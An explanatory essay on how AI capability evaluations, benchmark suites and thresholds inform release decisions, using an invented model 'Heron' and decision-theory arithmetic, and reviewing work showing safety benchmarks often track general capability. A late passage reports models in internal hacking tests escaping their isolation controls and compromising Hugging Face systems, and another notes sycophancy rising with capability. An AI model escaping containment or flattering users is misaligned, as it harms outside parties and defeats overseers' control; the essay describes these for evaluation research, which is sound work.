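# General AI Benchmarks and Safety-Linked Capability Evaluations: How Test Results Come to Bear on Safety Decisions

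## What capability evaluations measure and what thresholds are for

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do under stated conditions. Testers give the model tasks, score its output and compare the score with a reference point, such as an earlier model or a trained person. They need different tests to measure what a model tends to do when left to itself, such as whether it deceives its users.

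Developers train general-purpose models on very large amounts of text and other data, and the same model can then write an essay, repair a program or answer a question about chemistry. Developers don't specify these abilities individually in advance, so they learn what a model can do by testing it. Much of this testing serves to compare models, usually with a general benchmark suite, which is a collection of tests across many subjects whose results are averaged into one score. A safety-linked evaluation is narrower. Its designers start from a particular harm, work out which ability a model would have to supply for the harm to happen, and agree before the test what they will do if the model has that ability.

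### How a test works

The simplest test is a set of questions with an answer key. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. Other tests require the model to complete a task. In SWE-bench, the model receives a real bug report from a software project and must fix the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. When a program can't grade the answer, as with a long written plan for an experiment, specialists grade it, often alongside answers from human experts.

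Some evaluations test people instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes trials in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The model's uplift is how much better the group with access does than the group using only existing tools. If 10% of novices succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 30% succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of three.

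A model's score also depends on the prompt, the tools and the computing time it gets. Elicitation, as evaluators call it, means bringing out a model's best performance, and it is easy to do badly. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, records in the version history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

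A test score is meant to measure a construct, an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly. For example, an evaluator might infer a model's skill at finding out why a laboratory procedure failed from its 71 correct answers to 100 written questions about failed procedures. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating the score as a measure of the construct. It is higher if people who do well on the written questions also do well in the laboratory, and lower if the model saw the answers during training.

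### Two reports on one model

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, and a release manager has to choose between releasing it, releasing it with extra safeguards and holding it back. Two reports arrive. In the first, Heron averages 88% over fifty academic subjects. In the second, beginners who worked with Heron completed a dangerous laboratory step three times as often as beginners who worked without it. (Heron and its numbers are invented.)

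The manager can use the 88% if there is a suitable model to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently below one that the company has already judged safe enough to release, the new model is probably acceptable too. If Heron's predecessor had averaged 91% and done no damage in a year of use, Heron's 88% would be mildly reassuring, and more so if the biology subjects alone showed the same gap. But if Heron is the strongest model the company has built, the company has no stronger model to compare it with. Nobody has agreed to take any action at 88%, or at 95%. The average also doesn't show how Heron did in each subject, since 98% in five biology subjects and just under 87% in the other forty-five would also average 88%.

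The trial is much more relevant to the decision because it tests a dangerous step and isolates what Heron added. But the manager still needs the actual success rates, since "three times as often" could mean a rise from 2% to 6% or from 30% to 90%. With fifty beginners in each group, a difference of one success against three could easily be luck, but fifteen against forty-five could not. The manager also needs to know whether this step was what had been stopping people, or whether they would have failed at the next one anyway.

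No trial can determine how much uplift is too much. Someone has to decide that by setting a threshold, preferably before the result is in, when the prospect of delaying a launch is not yet influencing the decision.

### From a harm to a cut-off score

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a given harm with a model, and by which steps. For Heron, it might describe a person with an undergraduate degree in biology, working alone, who obtains a pathogen, grows it and releases it. Domain experts then look for the bottleneck capability, the ability whose absence currently prevents the harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of practical laboratory skill. If novices fail at laboratory work, evaluators should test whether the model helps them complete it.

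A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, such as a chance of less than one in ten thousand per year that Heron contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. No test of a model measures this, so developers use a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a stated safety action becomes due. One such level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Companies use these terms differently. Meta, for example, uses "risk threshold" for levels that it defines by uplift.

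That capability threshold is a statement about the world, but a test produces a number, so evaluators need a cut-off score. This is the test result they take to show that the threshold may have been reached, for instance that a quarter of beginners complete the step with Heron's help. Calculating the score is a separate problem, and many developers avoid committing to one in public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by a research group that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic as unusual for relying heavily on benchmark figures. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative, arguing that the field's understanding is still at an early stage. This flexibility means that two honest evaluators can look at the same result and disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

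Anyone who measures uplift must also choose a baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. If each new model were instead compared only with one released a few months before, many small steps could add up to a large danger without any single model showing much uplift. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) does allow a moving comparison at a later stage, when staff judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable may consider that similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. This is a fair description of one company's marginal effect, but it also lets the least careful developer loosen the standard for the rest.

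A full assessment takes time, and models improve in the meantime, so some developers add an early-warning threshold below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind conducts an analysis and prepares a response plan. If it concludes that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may be to update the alert threshold.

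### From broad suites to if-then commitments

General benchmark suites came before safety-linked evaluations. After MMLU, a Stanford group published HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022, which tested many models under the same conditions and reported qualities such as fairness and toxicity alongside accuracy. These suites gave researchers a common way to compare models, but they weren't designed to trigger safeguards. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities proposed in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* that developers should test models directly for dangerous capabilities, test separately whether the models are inclined to use them, and use the results in decisions about training and release.

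Company policies followed within months. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out that December (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024 (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, but only nine include capability thresholds, so the other three don't specify what level of ability would require the safeguards. The threats the policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

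Most of these policies are structured as conditional promises. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it designed the first to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It called these sets AI Safety Levels, described the second and third in detail, and left the fourth and above largely undefined until it knew more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

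Under Anthropic's if-then policy, building safeguards has gone better than determining when a model requires them. The company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and credits the policy with pushing it to build them, including classifiers that block dangerous content. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold proved far harder than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish.

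Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this ambiguity. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who want to develop biological weapons. Ruling out a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that a model lacks it. Under the original conditional promise, a developer would add safeguards once tests showed that a model was dangerous, but several have in practice added them once tests could no longer show that it was safe.

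### Who uses the results now

Developers are still the main users, because they decide what to train and release. The current frameworks of the three companies differ in what a threshold sets in motion:

- Anthropic's version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards that the company plans regardless of its competitors and with a more ambitious set for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.
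- Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development as well.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.1, of April 17, 2026, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks and lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant ones, and uses early-warning evaluations to assess how close a model is to either.

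Anthropic has moved furthest from the original design. It now writes that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed, and it asks developers for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. OpenAI's framework may change soon too, since the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise it. The existing version has already led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release of Astra, as *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, in this case for cybersecurity.

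General benchmarks still have a role in safety decisions. Google DeepMind's framework directs staff to consider general benchmark scores, among other things, when judging whether a new version of an already assessed model has changed enough to need a fresh assessment. This is a sensible use of a measure that is broad and easy to run, since it only has to detect that something has changed.

Government institutes also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines leading models before release, often by arrangement with the developer. This gives ministers and the developer a second assessment from outside the company launching the product.

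Regulators mostly use evaluation results indirectly, by requiring developers to set thresholds and explain them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both sets of rules. In the passages METR quotes, both the California law and the European code let developers choose the thresholds.

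## Naming the decision that the result could change

The first step in designing a safety-linked evaluation comes before anyone writes a test question. The designers write down who will decide what, by when, and which result leads to which action. For Heron, the invented model from the previous section, the entry might read:

> The release manager will decide by March 1 whether to release Heron with a filter that blocks advice on dangerous laboratory work. The release manager will include the filter if the trial shows that Heron enables beginners to complete the dangerous step, or if the trial is late or unclear. If the trial shows that Heron doesn't enable them to complete it, the release manager will release Heron without the filter.

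The last sentence is easy to forget, but trials do run late and come back unclear, as Anthropic's long laboratory trial did.

### Who decides, what and when

The person named has to be able to act. The Frontier Model Forum describes decision-makers who are separate from the testing team, can stop a release or a training run, and formally accept whatever risk remains. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. It's hard to tell from a policy document whether an overseer would use such powers, but in this case there is some evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

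Release is only one of the decisions that a test result could change, as OpenAI's Astra model illustrates. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, paused some work and slowed the model down. That month OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened the security of its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller experiments. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that, after further evaluations convinced OpenAI that Astra was at the Critical level, the company decided to release it broadly but give only a limited group of testers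 its full cyber abilities.

The decision's deadline limits which tests are worth considering. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a comparison on automated benchmarks takes days, and that a test of a bottleneck capability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need following up. A trial with human beginners takes too long to inform a decision due next week. Some deadlines fall well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

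Testing more often than anyone can act on the results has little point. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluation program produced findings every two weeks, while its engineers changed the live system three times in five months. The paper takes this as a sign that the company lacked the capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information, but the same pattern would appear if the company bundled many changes into a few releases.

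Developers differ in how they link results to actions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes companies that use thresholds as tripwires, which stop a release or further development, from companies that use them as ladders, with specific safeguards at each level. Either approach works here if the company writes down the action beforehand. Writing down the whole test method beforehand is harder to defend, because evaluators often discover flaws in a design only while running it. The Frontier Model Forum considers full preregistration undesirable in some cases for this reason. A sensible compromise is to fix the decision and its actions beforehand but let testers change the method if they record why.

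### Why the decision comes before the test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators must know which decisions depend on a test before they start to build it, because the decision affects every feature of the test. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. Their example throughout the paper is a decision-maker who must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure.

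They would first ask whether the test result will be the only basis for the decision or one of several, and whether experts will interpret it or an automatic system will turn it into a verdict. In their example, experts interpret the result, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction. This narrow scope saves work, since nobody needs to build a nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

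The right scoring method also depends on the decision. Suppose a model completes nine of the ten steps of a simulated attack and fails at the last. A score of zero is reasonable if the decision is about models that act alone, since the attack failed, but badly misleading if it is about models that help people, because a person might manage the tenth step. Designers who pick a scoring method before they know the decision choose between these two cases unintentionally.

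Gekker and colleagues also point out that an evaluation can fail in two ways. If it misses a dangerous capability, someone may release a dangerous model. If it is too strict, it holds back useful models, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real danger appears. Designers can't balance these errors without knowing what action would follow from each result. Naming the decision is therefore the step on which the rest of Gekker and colleagues' method builds, from the threat model to the capability threshold.

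Their paper is a practitioners' perspective and contains no experiment comparing evaluations designed this way with others. But simple arithmetic shows why the decision matters.

### How likely the danger must be before acting

The filter on Heron must be either turned on or left off, even though the evidence for turning it on comes in degrees. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence and decision. Doctors have used the idea since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* explains their answer, which is the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

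For an AI model, let *p* be the probability that it has the dangerous capability. The miss cost, *M*, is the harm that follows if the model is dangerous and nobody acts. The false-alarm cost, *F*, is what the developer and its users lose if someone acts and the model was harmless. Then:

- the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*
- the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *M*

Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently, when *p* is larger than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

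Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. *M* should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If the filter would stop half the attacks, the manager should count half the damage.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied the same reasoning to feverish patients in Burkina Faso. They assumed that treatment kills at most one patient in 10,000. Untreated malaria adds a 3.7% risk of death for children under five and 0.14% for older patients. If only deaths are counted, treatment is therefore worthwhile when the probability of malaria exceeds 0.3% in a young child or 7.1% in an older patient. The drug is equally safe for both groups, but untreated malaria is much more likely to kill a young child, so the child's threshold is lower.

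For Heron, suppose that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so *M* is 20 and *F* is 1. The manager should turn the filter on if the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Before any test, her experts put the probability at 10%, so without further information she should turn the filter on.

### When a test can change the action

A "pass" is a result that suggests the model is harmless. How much a pass should reassure the manager depends on its likelihood ratio, the share of dangerous models that would pass divided by the share of harmless models that would. A ratio of 1 means dangerous models pass just as often as harmless ones, so a pass is no evidence that the model is harmless. A pass is more reassuring the closer the ratio is to 0.

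To update a probability, the manager converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. She can choose between a general test of scientific knowledge and a test linked to the dangerous laboratory step:

| | General test | Linked test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 63% | 18% |
| Harmless models that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.7 | 0.2 |
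| Probability of danger after a pass | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 29% | 48% |
| Filter after a pass | On | Off |
| Filter after a fail | On | On |

The general test does correlate with danger, since a fail nearly triples the probability. But the probability stays above 4.8% whether Heron passes or fails, so the manager turns the filter on either way and doesn't need the test for this decision. A pass on the linked test lowers the probability below 4.8%, so she can release Heron without the filter.

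The value of information is the expected improvement that a signal makes possible in a specified decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses this definition to judge explanations of how a model behaves, and it applies equally well to test results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models like Heron are dangerous. If the manager puts the filter on all of them, she gets 900 false alarms at a loss of 1 each, for a total of 900. If she follows the linked test, she misses 18 dangerous models at a loss of 20 each and puts an unneeded filter on 90 harmless ones, for a total of 360 + 90 = 450. The linked test therefore reduces the loss by 0.45 per model, and she should accept up to that much loss from running it, including any loss from delay.

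The general test has no benefit if she ignores it. Trusting it would do harm, because releasing every model that passes would let 63 dangerous ones through, for a total loss of 1,350.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required strength of a test in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. A pass can justify release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the product of the cost ratio (*M*/*F*) and the prior odds. For Heron, this limit is 9/20, or 0.45.

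Many tests fall short of this. Kaur considers using a 520-prompt benchmark to tell whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. If the model produces none, the ratio is still 0.77, which would take Heron's manager from 10% to 7.9%. By the same formula, she would need about 1,600 clean prompts to reach a ratio of 0.45. The numbers grow quickly with higher stakes. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, Kaur calculates 915 clean prompts if the suspected harm rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts written from the same template overlap, so a real test would need more.

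More aggressive testing helps only if it distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign is 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one. If the procedure succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would not help tell them apart.

The malaria study shows the same contrast between useful and useless testing. In the rainy season, a feverish child under five had a 63% probability of malaria, while the test could change the decision only if the probability was below about 3%. Bisoffi and colleagues therefore recommended treating these children without a test. Older patients had a 25% probability, within the 3% to 61% range where the result could change the decision. But once the researchers counted money as well as deaths, the test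 was worth at most €0.64 and cost €0.71. They also mention earlier studies in which health workers treated patients for malaria despite a negative result, a situation in which even an accurate test has no value.

A test that is useless for one decision can be useful for another. If Heron's manager had started from 3% instead of 10%, she would have left the filter off by default. A fail on the general test would have raised the probability to about 10%, and she would have turned the filter on. At these costs, the general test can change the decision when the starting probability is between 1.3% and 6.7%, and the linked test can change it when the starting probability is between 0.6% and 20%.

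Several weak tests can also be enough when combined. Three independent passes, each with a ratio of 0.7, would have a combined ratio of 0.34, which is enough for Heron. But general tests are rarely independent, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining evidence in a Bayesian network because no single benchmark can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Such a network explicitly models how the probabilities depend on each other.

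### Guessed numbers, many users and unlisted dangers

One objection is that nobody knows *M*, *F* or the starting probability. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, because it handles poorly harms that people can't quantify or that fall on the public. They mention robust decision making as an alternative, which means testing each option against many possible futures instead of one best estimate. Planners use it for climate and disaster risk.

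We think the complaint is right about single numbers, but ranges are often enough.

With a starting probability of 10%, the linked test can change the decision if a miss is anywhere from about 1.1 to 45 times as bad as a false alarm, so the manager doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 15 or 40. If a miss might be 100 times as bad, a pass on the linked test is too weak to justify leaving the filter off, and the manager turns it on whatever the result. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger were in roughly this position.

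A manager who refuses to estimate how bad each error would be still makes an implicit judgment about it. If she believes that the probability is 10% and releases Heron without a filter, she is treating a miss as less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors often make such judgments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. Some consequences can also be measured. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

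Deciding whose losses to count is harder. False alarms mostly hurt the developer, through delays and weaker products, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so a developer has a reason to choose a low *M*. Kaur proposes that evaluators publish the cost ratio and the prior odds along with the result. Outsiders could then at least see the assumptions behind the decision.

Another objection is that one evaluation serves many users, who won't all face the same decision as the developer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote in a 2025 call for research proposals that governments, regulators and society at large all need reliable measurements of AI capabilities. Evaluators can respond by writing a separate entry for each user. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to state the intended audience, the decisions each audience should use the results for, and the uses it should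 avoid. For tests aimed at governments, *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) advises choosing capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act.

Some of these decisions will be small. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent but doesn't affect whether the agent launches. Users who weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently can share a test if the evaluators publish how often dangerous and harmless reference models pass it. A minister and a release manager can then each apply their own threshold. If one user worries about models that act alone and another about models that help people do harm, they may need two tests.

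The best objection concerns dangers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how models in the company's internal tests of hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests thus exposed a danger other than the one they were measuring. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the list as the work goes on. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run evaluations outside their required schedule to check whether their threat models are right.

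Exploratory testing is therefore worth funding, and its results can change the decision about where to look next. It needs a share of the testing budget and a named person with time to follow up what the testers find. But finding nothing can't support a release. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts, a single harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher harm rate by 1.54, while finding none multiplies them by 0.77, which is weaker evidence. If testers can reproduce the harmful output, they have also shown that the model is capable of it, which no number of runs without it can disprove. They can then add the new danger to the list and decide who will act on it, by when, and what a test built for it would have to show.

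## Checking whether a general benchmark suite can answer the question

Building a test for a particular danger takes time, but scores from general benchmark suites usually exist already. Heron's developer, for instance, has the 88% average over fifty academic subjects. It makes sense to check whether existing scores could change the decision before designing a new test. They could if the dangerous ability rises and falls with general ability, and researchers have measured how closely the two are related.

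### How many scores become one number

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, even when the subjects have little in common. Psychologists see the same pattern in people's scores on different mental tests, and call what the scores share the general factor.

Researchers often use principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark results to a single score. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that each has the same average and spread. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. This sum, called the first principal component, is the model's score. It would capture all the variation in the table if the benchmarks were perfectly correlated. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, cites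 earlier work in which the first principal component captured about 80% of the variation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index reaches a single number by another route. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

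WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 on the paper's scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score about 6% and 61%.

Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers used WinoGrande to fix both. Epoch AI, the research group that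 publishes the index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation between models.

### Order without distance

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scales like this one can rank models but can't measure the distances between them. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

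In the Epoch index, the shape of the σ curve determines the distances. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. This curve isn't the only one that fits the data. Lewis points to a comparison by the index's developers in which a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores about equally well.

He accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the leading models of the day. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like an acceleration. The formula can correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Otherwise, it can only rank the models.

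Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But it warns, more importantly for safety, that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

Lewis's argument is a weaker objection to cut-off scores, because a cut-off depends only on the order of the scores. If every model above a certain score can do something dangerous, stretching the scale doesn't change that. The argument is a stronger objection to treating the distance between scores as a safety margin. Suppose Heron scores "only three points" above a predecessor that did no harm. Those three points could include the step at which beginners start to succeed in the laboratory.

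Even the ranking is uncertain for models with similar scores. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152 (interval 149 to 157). The intervals overlap, so a manager couldn't safely conclude that GPT-5.2 was the weaker model.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark described as a safety benchmark may still mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on the safety benchmarks then in common use. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

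They first gave 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, which included MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. This component captured 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

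| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear context | Answering questions about social groups when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
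| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting prompts that a program has optimised to defeat safeguards | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capability test. A developer could raise its score just by training a larger model. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and the tests of stereotypes and of resistance to attacks fell below that threshold. Sycophancy, by contrast, became worse as models became more capable.

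How a benchmark is scored could matter as much as what it tests. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, its correlation with MMLU accuracy was 0.96. The correlation was 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

One reply is that an improvement can be real even if it comes from general ability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't. Their complaint is mainly about who gets credit and where effort goes. It doesn't follow that a benchmark highly correlated with general ability is wrong, or that one with a low correlation is good.

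Later work supports much of the original finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to their rankings on capability tests than to one another. BBQ's accuracy score, which developers often report as their only measure of bias, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. The researchers don't treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof of poor design, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Tests of over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, were a clear exception because they measured something that capability tests did not.

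These correlations make it look odd that one company's safety framework, quoted in a December 2025 assessment of such frameworks, offers TruthfulQA, BBQ and GLUE as indicators of risk. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and Ren and colleagues found that parts of it have a correlation of 0.62 with general capability. BBQ's correlation with capability depends on which half of the benchmark the company used. None of the three tests whether a model can help someone cause a catastrophe.

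TruthfulQA could even mislead a manager about such a danger. Ren and colleagues also tested models on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Hazardous biology knowledge rose with the capability score, with a correlation of 0.88. Because TruthfulQA scores also correlated strongly with the capability score, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and hazardous biology knowledge must be at least 0.43. The models that looked safer on TruthfulQA therefore tended to answer more of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

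### Where a suite without a safety link falls short

#### Missing coverage

A benchmark suite can't inform a decision about a capability it doesn't test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to consider. They used a language model to classify the questions, after checking its judgments against experts' judgments on a sample of 597.

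Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The researchers found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. But they counted more than 100,000 questions as tests of a tendency to hallucinate, largely because they treated a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question as a hallucination.

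The study shows that a developer can report scores on several well-known benchmarks and almost 200,000 questions while providing next to no evidence about biological weapons. It doesn't show that nobody tests for such dangers. Its six benchmarks include MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, but the researchers left out coding and mathematics, and included no test built for a specific hazard.

#### Averages that hide one skill

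An average can hide a sudden improvement in one skill, just as Heron's 88% could hide a much higher score in biology. If one of a suite's forty benchmarks tests hacking, and a model's score on it jumps from 20% to 80% while its other scores stay the same, the average rises by 1.5 points, which looks like a routine update. In the Bench-2-CoP collection, a model that went from correctly answering none of the 17 questions on weapons threats to answering all of them would raise its overall score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

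Models often have uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field.

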